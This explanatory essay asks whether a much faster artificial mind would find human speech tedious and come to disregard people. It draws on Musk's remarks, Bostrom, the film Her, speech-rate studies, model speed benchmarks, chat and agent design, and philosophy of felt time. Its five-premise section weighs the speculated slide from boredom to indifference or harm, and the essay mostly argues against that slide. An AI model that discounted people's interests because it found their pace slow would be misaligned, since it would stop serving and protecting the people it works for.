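# Would a much faster artificial mind find human conversation tedious, and would that shape how it treats people?

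## What is the argument that a fast machine would be bored by people?

Computers carry out their basic operations far faster than nerve cells do, and some researchers expect artificial minds to think much faster than people one day. Some technologists and writers infer that such a mind would find human conversation tedious, because even brisk speech would reach it as a few words separated by long silences. On this view, the machine would grow bored, lose interest in people and eventually stop caring what happens to them. Proponents usually present the idea as an image or an aside, without stating the steps of the argument.

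Much of the present debate about AI concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed list, often with a hundred thousand entries or more. Given some text, the model calculates how likely each token is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes an instruction, other software carries it out, and the result is added to the model's text before it writes the next instruction. An agent can run for hours without a person typing anything. The best-known pictures of the bored machine mostly predate these systems and assume a different kind of mind, one that is awake the whole time, as a person is.

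### Musk, Bostrom and *Her*

The most quoted version comes from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who debated Alibaba co-founder Jack Ma at an AI conference in Shanghai in August 2019. Boreham and Ding published a transcript in *Musk, Ma differ on status of computers vs humans*. Musk asked the audience to imagine a computer capable of many exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion arithmetic operations per second). To it, "a millisecond is an eternity", and human speech would sound like "very slow, tonal wheezing", similar to whale song. Musk put human output at a few hundred bits per second, or a few thousand on a generous estimate, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Computers can exchange a trillion bits (a terabit) per second. He concluded that the computer "will just get impatient, if nothing else", and that dealing with people would be like talking to a tree.

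Musk made the point about slowness while describing the good outcome. He had just said he hoped the machines would be nice, and he introduced the point with the words "assuming that benign scenario". He was also making a case for Neuralink, his brain-implant company, which hopes to speed up communication between people and computers. Ma did not address the point about impatience. He replied that he was not a technical person and that nearly all predictions about the future turn out wrong.

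In August 2024, Elon Musk said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that even in the most benign case an AI will "get bored waiting for you to spit out a few words" (*Transcript for Elon Musk*). He argued that speech at a tenth of its normal pace would be agonizing, and that anyone who gets used to podcasts at one and a half times normal speed finds ordinary speed painfully slow. This is reasonable evidence about people, who have trouble following a slow speaker while doing something else, but it tells us little about a machine until we know whether it has the same trouble. Musk used the tree comparison again in September 2026, in an interview with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. According to 快科技, in *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), he put the human peak at about 100 bits per second and said that faster human communication would improve alignment, meaning the fit between what machines pursue and what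 people want.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had drawn a more careful picture in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom's term "speed superintelligence" covers a mind that does what a human mind can do, but much faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a biological brain that runs as software. Milan, in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces the passage. At ten thousand times human speed, the emulation reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. When a friend of flesh and blood drops a teacup, the emulation can watch it sink towards the carpet for several hours, while the friend's body slowly freezes into an "oops". (The hours are a little generous. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which at that ratio comes to an hour and a quarter.)

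In this passage, Bostrom's fast mind uses the time to order a new cup, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap, and he doesn't describe it as bored. He infers that, because the material world would seem so slow, a speed superintelligence would prefer to work with digital objects and might keep company mainly with minds of similar speed. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, treats a virtual existence, or a very tiny body, as a way of coping with the slowness of the world. These preferences fall well short of Musk's claim, since a mind can prefer quick company without finding slow company unpleasant.

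In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), Theodore falls in love with Samantha, his computer's operating system, and she eventually leaves him. She first asks to speak "post-verbally" with another AI, because she has no words for what she is feeling. Theodore then learns that she is holding 8,316 other conversations while she talks to him, and that she is in love with 641 others. When all the operating systems leave, Samantha compares her life with Theodore to a book she is now reading so slowly that "the spaces between the words are almost infinite". She says she now lives in those spaces and can no longer live in the book.

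In *Her*, Samantha tells Theodore she loves him as she leaves, and she compares their relationship to a book she deeply loves. She also has plenty to do between his words. A screenplay isn't evidence of what machines will do, but this one shows that a fast mind could conceivably experience long gaps in conversation, and even leave, without being bored or indifferent. That matters for anyone who assumes that long gaps, boredom, indifference and departure must go together.

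### Slow, sparse or dull

Reports of Musk's Shanghai remarks soon changed what he had said. BSS/AFP (2019) described devices that eventually tire of "dumb, slow humans", although the line about impatience concerned only slowness. Business Insider explained the data rates and then added that computers perceive time differently, as if these were the same fact. Five years later, the Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* quoted the tree line under a headline about whether a superintelligent AI would find humans boring, then discussed where human intelligence falls on a much longer scale. These reports mix three complaints: that people are slow, that they say little per second, and that what they say is uninteresting.

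How slow human speech seems to a machine depends on the speed ratio, which is how many seconds' worth of human thinking the machine does in one second. If the ratio is large, the pause between two spoken words is long for the machine, regardless of what is said. Writing removes much of this problem. A machine that receives a finished letter gets all of it at once, so it doesn't experience the week the writer spent on it as a delay unless it was waiting for the letter.

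Saying little per second is a matter of bandwidth, the amount of information that passes through a channel in a given time. On Musk's latest figure, a person talking without a break would need more than 300 years to produce what a terabit link carries in one second. But this compares a speaker with a cable, which carries data without thinking about it. Language models exchange text at a far lower rate. Picking one token from a list of 100,000 takes at most about 17 bits, so a model that writes 100 tokens per second produces no more than 1,700 bits per second, which is within Musk's generous estimate for human speech. Machines could exchange something richer than text, as Samantha does, but the terabit figure would still describe what the wiring can carry, and a mind may want much less information than that.

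Counting bits also leaves out how much meaning a listener gets from them. As Musk himself said on the podcast, one well-chosen word can convey as much as ten simple ones, and a shared reference can bring to mind a whole set of ideas the listener already knows. He granted that a narrow channel may help speakers by making them work out what matters most. If so, wider bandwidth could make human talk less interesting per word, and Musk expected people with faster connections to become more verbose.

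How interesting a conversation is depends on its content and on the listener. Musk came close to saying that AI would find human talk uninteresting in a separate remark in Shanghai. He said that chimpanzees do not really understand people and mostly care about other chimpanzees, and that the gap between people and AI would probably be much greater. His comparison is about a difference in kind of understanding, which Bostrom distinguishes from speed. Bostrom uses "quality superintelligence" for a mind that can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. A mind that had human tastes and depth and was merely faster would find human replies slow, but it would have no reason to think human conversation beneath it.

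Information can arrive slowly and still be interesting. After NASA's New Horizons probe flew past Pluto in 2015, it took more than a year to send its data home at one or two thousand bits per second, yet planetary scientists were delighted with what they received. Slow communication and dull content also need different remedies. A brain implant of the kind Musk proposes would let a person communicate faster, but it would not by itself make them think faster or have anything better to say.

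### The five premises

Neither Musk nor Bostrom lays out the route from speed to indifference step by step. Written out, it needs five premises:

1. Machines will think far faster than people.
2. A fast mind must sit through the gaps in human speech.
3. Sitting through them is tedious to it.
4. It avoids what is tedious.
5. Avoidance becomes indifference or harm.

Musk asserts the first three premises and implies the fourth. Bostrom argues for the first and expects fast minds to drift towards the company of other fast minds, but his reasoning doesn't depend on tedium. The last premise comes mostly from people who repeat the idea, though Musk's remark on alignment comes close to it. The argument needs every premise to be true, so someone who gives each one an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion only about a 33 per cent chance on the basis of this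 argument.

Physics and engineering bear on how fast machines can think (1). Sandberg (2018), a review of the consequences of faster computation, found that present computers are far from the physical limits on processing speed. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the laws of physics permit thinking at tens of thousands of times human speed, and possibly far more. Physical limits are a weak guide to what anybody will build, so measurements of working systems also matter.

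Premise (2), that a fast mind has to wait through the gaps, depends on software design. It holds only if the wait is blocking, meaning the system can do nothing else during it. Bostrom's emulation has no blocking wait, since it can read scientific papers and nap in the meantime. The relevant evidence is how real systems take in speech and what they do between words.

To assess the claim that waiting is tedious (3), we first need a psychological account of what boredom does for people. We can then ask whether a given machine has a mechanism with the same function. An emulation presumably would, since it copies a human brain. Language models are a harder case because they learn from human writing, which is full of complaints about boredom. A model can therefore produce such complaints whether or not it has such a mechanism.

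Experiments can test for avoidance (4) fairly directly. A researcher can offer a model a repetitive task and a varied one, make it carry out whichever it picks, and count the choices. Economists call a preference shown this way a revealed preference, and it is better evidence than a model's description of its own tastes. Such an experiment can find avoidance without settling whether the model feels anything.

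The step from avoidance to indifference or harm (5) is the hardest to test, because it concerns what a powerful machine would want. Indifference here means giving no weight to people's interests for their own sake, which is different from disliking their company. A nurse may find a patient's stories tedious and still work hard to keep the patient alive. Some of the evidence is analogy, such as the way people treat plants, and some is theory. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument, presents Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that cognitive abilities are largely independent of an intelligent system's final goals. If the thesis is right, we cannot infer from a machine's speed whether it cares about people. A fast machine might never have cared about them, or it might go on caring through any amount of tedium.

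Musk gave an example of the second possibility minutes after comparing people to trees. When Fridman asked what use a superintelligence would have for humans, Musk suggested that they might be a source of will. He said the cortex, the planning part of the brain, is much cleverer than the older limbic system, yet spends most of its effort trying to make the limbic system happy. A benign AI might likewise try to make people happy. He was speculating about machines from a rough picture of the brain, but his suggestion is incompatible with the idea that a faster, cleverer system must lose interest in a slower one.

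Fast machines could be dangerous even if the boredom argument is wrong. Sandberg worries that people may lose control of events that change too quickly for them to track, which can happen whether or not the machine gets bored.

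## How slow would human speech seem?

*Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) compared ten languages, some from small indigenous communities and some with many millions of speakers. In all ten, people avoid talking over each other and leave little silence between turns, and each language's average gap was within 250 milliseconds of the average for the whole set. The most common gap is around 200 milliseconds, according to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*, and a turn lasts just under two seconds on average. A more recent study of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average gap of 59 milliseconds.

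Nobody can think up a reply in 200 milliseconds. Finding a word and preparing to say it takes more than 600 milliseconds, and composing a sentence takes well over a second, so listeners start planning their answer while the other person is still talking. People therefore have little room to speed up a conversation for a fast listener.

How much information speech carries depends on how it is measured. For *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019), Coupé, Oh and colleagues recorded 170 people reading 15 short texts aloud in 17 languages. They multiplied each reader's syllables per second by the information in a typical syllable. A syllable carries more information when it is harder to guess from the one before it. Languages with less information per syllable, such as Spanish, tend to be spoken faster, and the average across all 17 languages was about 39 bits per second.

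In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that English narration at 160 words per minute conveys only 13 bits per second. They count about one bit per letter, because a reader who has seen all the preceding text can guess most of what comes next. Coupé and colleagues consider only the previous syllable, so they count as new much that a listener could have predicted. Zheng and Meister find similar rates in very different activities. For example, a champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds and takes in 65 bits, or 12 bits per second. They put human behaviour in general at roughly 10 bits per second.

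### Speed ratios from a hundred to a million

Suppose a machine hears a person talk in real time. Multiplying each interval by the speed ratio shows how much thinking the machine could do in the meantime:

| Interval | For a person | Ratio of 100 | Ratio of 10,000 | Ratio of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between speakers | 0.2 seconds | 20 seconds | 33 minutes | 2.3 days |
| One word of narration | 0.375 seconds | 38 seconds | 1 hour | 4.3 days |
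| A long sentence | 10 seconds | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 116 days |
| A long conversation | 1 hour | 4 days | 14 months | 114 years |

At a ratio of 100, talking with a person would be rather like texting a friend who replies within 15 minutes. At 10,000, it would be more like writing letters, with each sentence taking over a day to arrive. Musk's comparisons to a whale and a tree seem apt only at the right-hand end of the table. Whether the machine would experience any of these intervals as a wait is a separate question.

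### The pace of today's models

A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so narration at 160 words per minute is about 3.6 tokens per second. Published speeds for language models range from about 14 to several thousand times that pace. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models; OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026); EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026); *1000 Tokens/s*, a German article about a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi; and the chip start-up Taalas. Each figure is the speed at which one user receives text.

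| Model | Tokens per second | Multiple of speaking pace | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary speed | about 50 | 14 | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast mode | up to 750 | 210 | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 848 | 240 | EconoTimes |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro, fast mode | up to 1,200 | 340 | *1000 Tokens/s* |
| Llama 3.1 8B on a Taalas chip | about 17,000 | 4,800 | Taalas |

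People read faster than they talk. Zheng and Meister's figures imply a reading speed of roughly 340 to 540 words per minute in English, so GPT-6 Astra at ordinary speed writes only four to seven times as fast as a person reads. OpenAI has since also added a faster mode for Astra. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, puts it at up to eight times the standard speed, which would be around 400 tokens per second. That is a little over 100 times the pace of speech, close to the first ratio in the table of intervals. These speeds are rising quickly. A test on the same rack of Nvidia chips recorded 596 tokens per second about a month before DeepSeek's model reached 848.

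The Taalas figure is for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model far less capable than the others in the table. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) describes asking the model for a 100-page book about the meaning of life. The model instead produced an outline of a 14-chapter book in 0.064 seconds. Reading that outline aloud would take nearly five minutes.

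Some of the largest published numbers are poor measures of serial speed, the rate at which a system can do steps that must follow one another. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a November result in which a rack of Nvidia's newest chips produced 48,928 tokens per second while serving 1,536 requests at once, but each user received only 31.9 per second. The total is almost 14,000 times the pace of speech, while each user's rate is about nine times that pace. With five requests, each user received 160.9 tokens per second.

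Even a model's output speed for a single user doesn't quite show how much faster it thinks than a person, because the model may need more words to reach the same thought. Reasoning models write out a good deal of working before they answer, so someone chatting with one today is more likely to wait for the model than the other way round. When Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6 Astra at its low-effort setting, the model took 2.46 seconds to begin its answer, about twelve times the usual gap between human speakers.

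### Where the factor of ten million comes from

Writers on AI often give a much larger ratio, ten million, which they get by dividing the speed of transistors, the tiny switches in computer chips, by the speed of neurons. A transistor can switch about a billion times per second, and a fast neuron fires about 100 times per second. If thought sped up by the same factor, a ten-second sentence would seem to last more than three years.

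The 100 Hz figure is rough. Zheng and Meister report that neurons in the cortex fire only a few times per second on average, but that a single fibre of the optic nerve can signal the time of an event to within a millisecond. If thinking depends on timing this precise, the brain's effective clock speed is 1,000 Hz and the ratio drops to a million.

A more serious objection is that one switch of a transistor does much less than one step of thought. A person narrating at 160 words per minute takes about 280 milliseconds per token, long enough for a fast neuron to fire 28 times. A model at 50 tokens per second takes 20 milliseconds per token, during which a 1 GHz chip ticks 20 million times. The chip ticks ten million times as fast as the neuron fires, but each token takes about 700,000 times as many ticks as firings, so the model produces tokens only about 14 times as fast as the person.

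Most of those ticks are not steps in reasoning, and the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. A large model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, don't fit on an ordinary AI chip, so they have to be loaded from separate memory for every token. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, identifies this data transfer as the bottleneck for large models on such chips. Er writes for Cerebras, whose plate-sized chips avoid the bottleneck by keeping the weights on the chip.

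Figures in *Hardwired*, an article about Taalas, show how much moving weights from memory to the processor slows a model down. The same small Llama model runs at roughly 230 tokens per second on an Nvidia H200, which fetches its weights from memory beside the processor. It runs at 1,900 on a Cerebras chip and at 17,000 on a Taalas chip, where the weights are part of the circuitry. The three chips differ in other ways as well, but faster transistors alone can't explain the 74-fold difference between the slowest and the fastest.

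Heat also limits how fast a chip can run. Transistors give off a little heat each time they switch, and a chip that ran all of them at full speed would soon overheat. Clock speeds have therefore risen little in twenty years, and designers have instead added processors that work in parallel. Extra processors help a model serve more people or compute each token sooner, but they can't start the tenth step of an argument until the ninth is finished.

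A system with fast parts can still be slow overall. According to Zheng and Meister, one light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and all the cones in one eye together can transmit about 1.6 billion, but a person acts on only about 10 bits per second.

Something similar happens when a model does office work. Ultrafast mode generates tokens up to 14 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol's standard mode, but when Er compared the two on GDP-Val, a test of professional tasks, the faster mode was only 5.6 times as fast. If the full factor of 14 applied, about 12 per cent of the original time must have been spent on things a faster chip doesn't speed up, such as running other software. If that share stayed fixed, Amdahl's law implies that even instant token generation would make the job less than nine times as fast.

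Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote If Anyone Builds It, answer the point about serial steps by counting only serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations in which each must wait for the one before it. Suppose representing how strongly a neuron is firing takes hundreds of transistors, and they must change state 1,000 times in a row for every firing. At a billion switches per second, the machine can simulate a million firings per second, against 100 in the brain, so it still thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person. Work done in parallel requires more hardware but no more time, and they point out that biological computation is mostly parallel.

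Their calculation covers the signal a neuron sends but not the computation that determines whether it fires. They acknowledge that there is no agreed figure for that computation, but they would be surprised if its shortest possible chain of steps were much longer than a thousand.

This holds up as an estimate of what physics allows. At 10,000 times human speed, a neural step of 10 milliseconds would take one microsecond. Light travels 300 metres in that time, so signals would have ample time to cross a large computer.

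At ten million times human speed, the same step would take a nanosecond. Light travels 30 centimetres in that time, so sending a signal would leave almost no time to process it. A ratio of 10,000 therefore looks possible in principle, but the speed of transistors does not imply that ten million is possible.

The estimate also assumes that every neuron has its own dedicated circuits, so nothing waits for memory. Taalas has built something similar for a small language model. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) explains that each chip runs only one model, and that anything beyond a small adjustment requires manufacturing a new chip. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about their simplest imaginary brain, which could not learn because its rules are fixed in the wiring. The chipmaker AMD nevertheless agreed in August 2026 to buy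 Taalas.

### Bits per second and speed of thought

In Shanghai, Musk compared bandwidth rather than transistors or tokens. His figure of a few hundred bits per second for human speech is about ten times what Coupé and colleagues measured. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 750 tokens per second, writes about 2,800 bits per second if its output is counted the way Zheng and Meister count speech. That is 210 times the rate of an English narrator.

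In people, too, bandwidth doesn't measure the amount of thought. A chess player with 32 legal moves conveys five bits by choosing one, whether the choice takes two seconds or half an hour. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits per second measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second. Pressing a key harder adds nothing, because the text stays the same. By the same reasoning, the sentences a writer considers and rejects add nothing, though they may take up most of the writer's effort.

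Zheng and Meister doubt that a brain implant would let Musk communicate faster. They call the belief that people have a rich inner life which speech is too slow to express "the Musk illusion". They argue that people could have any one of a thousand thoughts in the next second, and mistake this for having them all at once. They predict that Musk's brain, connected to a computer, would communicate at about 10 bits per second, a rate a telephone can handle.

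Short messages can also require a lot of thought from a machine. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, most of which have brief answers. Er reports that GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode got through them in 11 hours and 11 minutes, or about 16 seconds per question, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 needed nearly two minutes per question. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra averaged about 19 minutes per task in Artificial Analysis's tests. A person can say about 27 words in ten seconds, which is enough to pose a problem that a fast machine will still be working on long after the person stops speaking.

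## Would a fast mind have to wait between sentences?

A person listening to a slow speaker is awake the whole time, but a machine may be inactive between remarks, depending on its software. Chatbots, voice assistants and agents differ in this.

### Chat models

When someone sends a message to a chatbot, ordinary software adds it to the text of the conversation and passes the whole text to the model. The model writes its reply and ends with a token that means it has finished. Nothing more runs for that conversation until the person writes again. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) calls these two conditions the active and standby states, and defines standby as awaiting input without computation.

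The model does not even need to store the conversation. Anthropic tells developers that its interface to Claude is stateless by default, so they must send the full history with every request. They can also write Claude's earlier replies themselves, and the model will continue from those. Anthropic is testing an optional feature in which it stores the conversation instead, but a stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request.

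As a model processes text, it saves intermediate results for each token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. These saved results, called a key-value cache, may also stay in the computer's memory for a while. For a conversation of 10,000 tokens with a small model, the cache takes up about 1.4 gigabytes, according to *Dynamic HBM Repartitioning for Multi-Turn MoE Serving* (2026). If memory runs short, the server deletes old caches and rebuilds them from the text when the next message comes, so a conversation can resume where it left off even if its cache was deleted a week earlier.

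The chip is rarely idle while a person types, because it is working on other people's requests. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) describes how a server handles many requests at once. At each step it advances every active reply by one token, admits new requests and drops the finished ones. Each request has its own cache, and a model writing to one person normally has no access to what it is writing to the others, unlike Samantha in *Her*, who knows about her thousands of other conversations. The other requests therefore don't occupy the model in that conversation between the person's messages.

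A chat model therefore has no time between messages in which to be bored. It also can't tell how long the person took to reply. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can detect how many tokens a person sent, but not whether the person typed them slowly or pasted them in a second. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models on conversations in which they had to decide whether to repeat a tool call, such as a search. The models often failed to account for the time since the last message, so they relied too much on old information or too little on information that was still good.

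A model can know how long something took without having lived through that time. Developers can add the time to each message, which lets the model reason about the delays between them. Models can also estimate durations from the text itself. Wang and colleagues showed six models pairs of chatbot replies and asked which had taken longer to generate. Without hints, the models were right between 67 and 92 per cent of the time, and they mostly went by length.

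### Voice models that listen all the time

Some newer voice models come closer to Musk's picture. They are "full-duplex", meaning they listen and speak at the same time, so they have to keep computing when nobody is talking.

The model in *An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) divides time into 80-millisecond frames. In each frame, it takes in the latest slice of the person's audio and produces one token, either a piece of a word or a timing signal. Chen and colleagues explain that the model must run during silence because pausing it would turn it back into a system that takes turns, and a person could no longer interrupt it. While the model is silent, it chooses only whether to stay silent or start speaking in each frame. It makes that choice up to 125 times during a person's ten-second sentence.

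The *Covo-Audio Technical Report* (2026) describes another full-duplex model, which repeats one token until the person finishes speaking. The token is named after thinking, but it indicates only that the model is listening. *ReFrame* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that such agents are silent in up to 84 per cent of frames in routine services. When the person is silent too, the model's internal state hardly changes from one frame to the next. *The Silent Thought* (2026) suggests that this repetition may make a model perform worse.

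If any current system has an interval in which it could be bored, it is this kind. But these models are not fast in the sense that the boredom argument requires, because they process audio at the rate it arrives. On a faster chip, the model finishes the work for each frame sooner and then has nothing to compute until the next frame arrives. The usual gap of 200 milliseconds between speakers lasts two and a half steps on any chip. As with text, the person is often the one who waits. In *Ultra Instinct*, the roboticist Eric Jang wrote that voice assistants took half a second to a second to respond.

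Engineers see the repeated frames as waste. Zhou and colleagues built software that computes several frames of silence ahead when neither side is speaking, and discards the surplus if the person starts to talk. While the person is talking, it collects several frames and processes them together. This reduced computing time by 19 to 31 per cent on five models, with little change in their output. The software can use the saved time to look things up and consult another language model, which raised the number of correct spoken answers on one test of factual questions from 86 to 205. *The Silent Thought* describes a different approach, in which the model is trained to reason while the person is speaking. Both designs reduce the share of the model's listening time taken up by empty repetition.

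### Agents that wait for a result

Agents often do have to wait. An agent that starts a long program can't write its next instruction until it has the result. Waiting agents still hold large caches in memory, so *Idleness is Relative* (2026) proposes ranking agents by how idle they are. The busiest keep their caches in the chip's fast memory, the next group's caches move to slower memory, and the rest lose theirs until they need them.

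The task is blocked in such cases, but the model doesn't wait through the delay, because it isn't running. In the text it works from, the result comes right after the instruction, whether the program took a second or a night. The same is true when an agent stops to ask a person for permission and the person has gone to bed.

Designers can also give an agent something to do while it waits. *IdleSpec* (2026) has the agent draft several plans for its next step while a tool is running, then choose or combine them when the result arrives. *Sleep-time Compute* (2025) uses the time between a person's questions to have the model draw conclusions in advance from a document it already has and will be asked about. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that this cuts the computation needed at question time to about a fifth for the same accuracy, and that it works best when the questions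 are easy to predict. A model set up this way runs while the person is away, but it is working on that person's material.

An agent that polls does accumulate a record of the wait. Suppose a developer tells it to check every five minutes whether a person has replied. After eight hours, its text contains 96 checks, nearly all of which found no reply, and the model processes this record each time it runs. This is a dull job, but the developer can easily spare the agent from it by having a simple program do the checking and start the model only when there is a reply.

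### A ten-second sentence at 10,000 times human speed

Future systems may be built differently, so suppose that a mind runs continuously at 10,000 times human speed. A sentence that takes a person ten seconds to say would last 100,000 subjective seconds for the mind, or nearly 28 hours. Suppose also that the mind needs one subjective minute to understand the sentence and decide what to say.

If the mind can do other things while it waits, the conversation takes up 60 of its 100,000 seconds, or 0.06 per cent of its time. If it can do nothing else until the reply arrives (a blocking wait), the conversation takes up all of its time, and it spends nearly all of that waiting.

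The faster a mind is, the more it matters whether it can do other things while it waits. If it can, the conversation takes up 6 per cent of its time at a speed ratio of 100 and 0.0006 per cent at a million, so greater speed makes people less of a burden. If it can't, the wait grows from minutes to months over the same range, and people become more of a burden.

The free mind might need some time to recall where the conversation was. If that took ten subjective minutes, the conversation would still take up only 0.66 per cent of its time. The mind also wouldn't have to listen as each word was spoken, because a simple program could record the sentence and play it back at the mind's own pace in a thousandth of a second. It couldn't then nod along or interrupt, but many people manage without that when they exchange voice messages.

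A woman who spends an hour a week on letters to a friend abroad gives them 0.6 per cent of her week, ten times the fast mind's share. She isn't bored between letters, because she does other things. She may find the letters themselves boring, but faster post wouldn't change that. If she needs her friend's answer before she can buy a house, she may lose the house because of the delay, but she is still free to do other things while she waits.

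In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, fast artificial Minds run spaceships and enormous habitats while chatting with many of the inhabitants at the same time. In *Excession* (1996), they spend their spare time exploring imaginary universes with different laws of physics. A mind that runs at 10,000 times human speed and spends a minute of its own time thinking about each ten-second sentence can keep up with more than 1,600 people talking at once. With Samantha's 8,316 conversations, it would have 12 seconds to think about each sentence.

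A copy of a human brain presumably has human limits, so it may not be able to split its attention in this way. But it could change its speed. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) works out what a society of brain emulations, or "ems", might be like if they were cheap to make. He estimates that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed, and that an em could change speed by moving to different hardware. An em with a human visitor could slow down to talk at the visitor's pace.

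An em might also stop running while it waits. Hanson thinks that ems could afford to save a copy of themselves every five subjective minutes. An em that stopped after asking a question, and restarted from its saved state when the answer arrived, would not experience the wait, much like a chat model.

Ems and their employers have a financial reason to slow down when they listen to people. At a thousand times human speed, which Hanson considers typical, an hour of listening to a person lasts nearly six subjective weeks and costs about a thousand times as much as listening at human speed. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that a slow em needs about as much memory as a fast one, so slowing down further saves little once memory is the main expense. Hanson's forecasts depend on cheap emulations and strong competition, neither of which exists yet. But the basic incentive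 is already visible in how companies run language models, since they don't pay for computation in a conversation while nobody is talking.

### Does faster thinking mean longer experience?

The figure of 28 hours measures thinking. Saying that the mind would experience 28 hours is a further claim, and it assumes that the mind has experiences at all.

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that a conscious emulation would experience more subjective time if it ran faster. In their version of Bostrom's falling teacup example, the emulation runs at a thousand times human speed, so one second of clock time contains 17 minutes of subjective time. They distinguish subjective time from a person's impression of how fast time is passing. A stimulant may make thoughts race, but in their view it leaves the rate of subjective time about the same, because it probably doesn't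 speed up the brain's basic computations much.

They then formulate the principle that when the length of an experience matters morally in its own right, its subjective length is what counts. If that is correct, a four-year prison term for a fast emulation should perhaps last only a couple of days by the clock, and a conscious mind that had to wait 28 subjective hours for someone to finish a spoken sentence would have a serious complaint. Bostrom and Yudkowsky offer the principle as an example of the kind of rule that a society with such minds would have to consider, and they say explicitly that they are not arguing for it.

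In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2025) argues that we have no good reason to think the subjective length of an experience matters to welfare. He distinguishes how long people judge an experience to be from how long it feels. Someone who is in pain for six minutes but thinks it was five is no better off for the mistake. So if subjective length matters, it must be because of how the time feels, and it is hard to say what that feeling consists of.

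Mogensen also observes that time presumably seems neither fast nor slow to any mind in its normal state, whether that of a person, a hummingbird or a fast emulation. This weakens Musk's comparison with podcasts, since the listeners he describes find ordinary speech slow only because they are used to something faster. A machine that had always been fast would not have experienced such a change, although a copy of a human brain might remember one.

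Mogensen examines two theories of felt duration. On one, people feel how long an event lasts by comparing it with the pace of their own thoughts. This would explain why time seems to slow down in an accident. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. On this theory, a fast mind might well find a sentence very long. But Mogensen doubts that there are natural units for an amount of thought. If there aren't, we may have no way to compare the felt time of two very different minds.

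Mogensen argues that the pace of someone's thoughts relative to outside events, even where we can compare the two, does not in itself make a pain worse. Boredom may be a harder case for his view, because a mismatch between quick thoughts and slow events seems to be part of what makes a slow speaker tiresome. The pace of thought may therefore affect how unpleasant the wait is, as well as how long it feels. Mogensen allows for such effects, since he accepts that changes in thinking can make an experience more intense.

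The other theory holds that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that an event feels longer when it fills more of them. Mogensen can see only one general reason why extra frames would make a pain worse. People may be unconscious for tiny moments between frames, and a faster mind may have shorter gaps, so that pain fills more of each second. If each frame lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap *y* milliseconds, shortening the gaps can multiply the pain by at most 1 + *y*/*x*, which happens when they close completely. If people are conscious for half of each second, the pain could at most double. For speed to make an experience 10,000 times worse in this way, people would have to be conscious for only a ten-thousandth of their waking lives.

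Many people reject Mogensen's conclusion because of a thought experiment in which a computer runs the same detailed simulation of a woman's life several times, once in under an hour and once over decades. Each run performs the same computations and produces the same experiences, so it seems that each life must contain the same amount of pleasure and pain. If so, clock time can't be what determines that amount.

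Mogensen replies that "feels the same" is less clear than it sounds. To compare two lives moment by moment, we have to decide which moments correspond. Matching them by the clock makes the fast life and the slow life differ almost everywhere, while matching them by subjective time already assumes that subjective time is the right measure. Allowing any one-to-one matching doesn't help, because a steady pain of one second would then count as the same as a steady pain of two seconds, which is surely worse.

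A reader of *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen's plainer summary of his paper, made a good objection. Raising a processor's clock speed shortens the pauses between steps but doesn't make the signals travel faster. If a mind experiences nothing during those pauses, shortening them removes no experience, just as shortening a dreamless sleep removes none. On this view, the fast simulation has all the experience of the slow one in less time, so the 28 hours are real.

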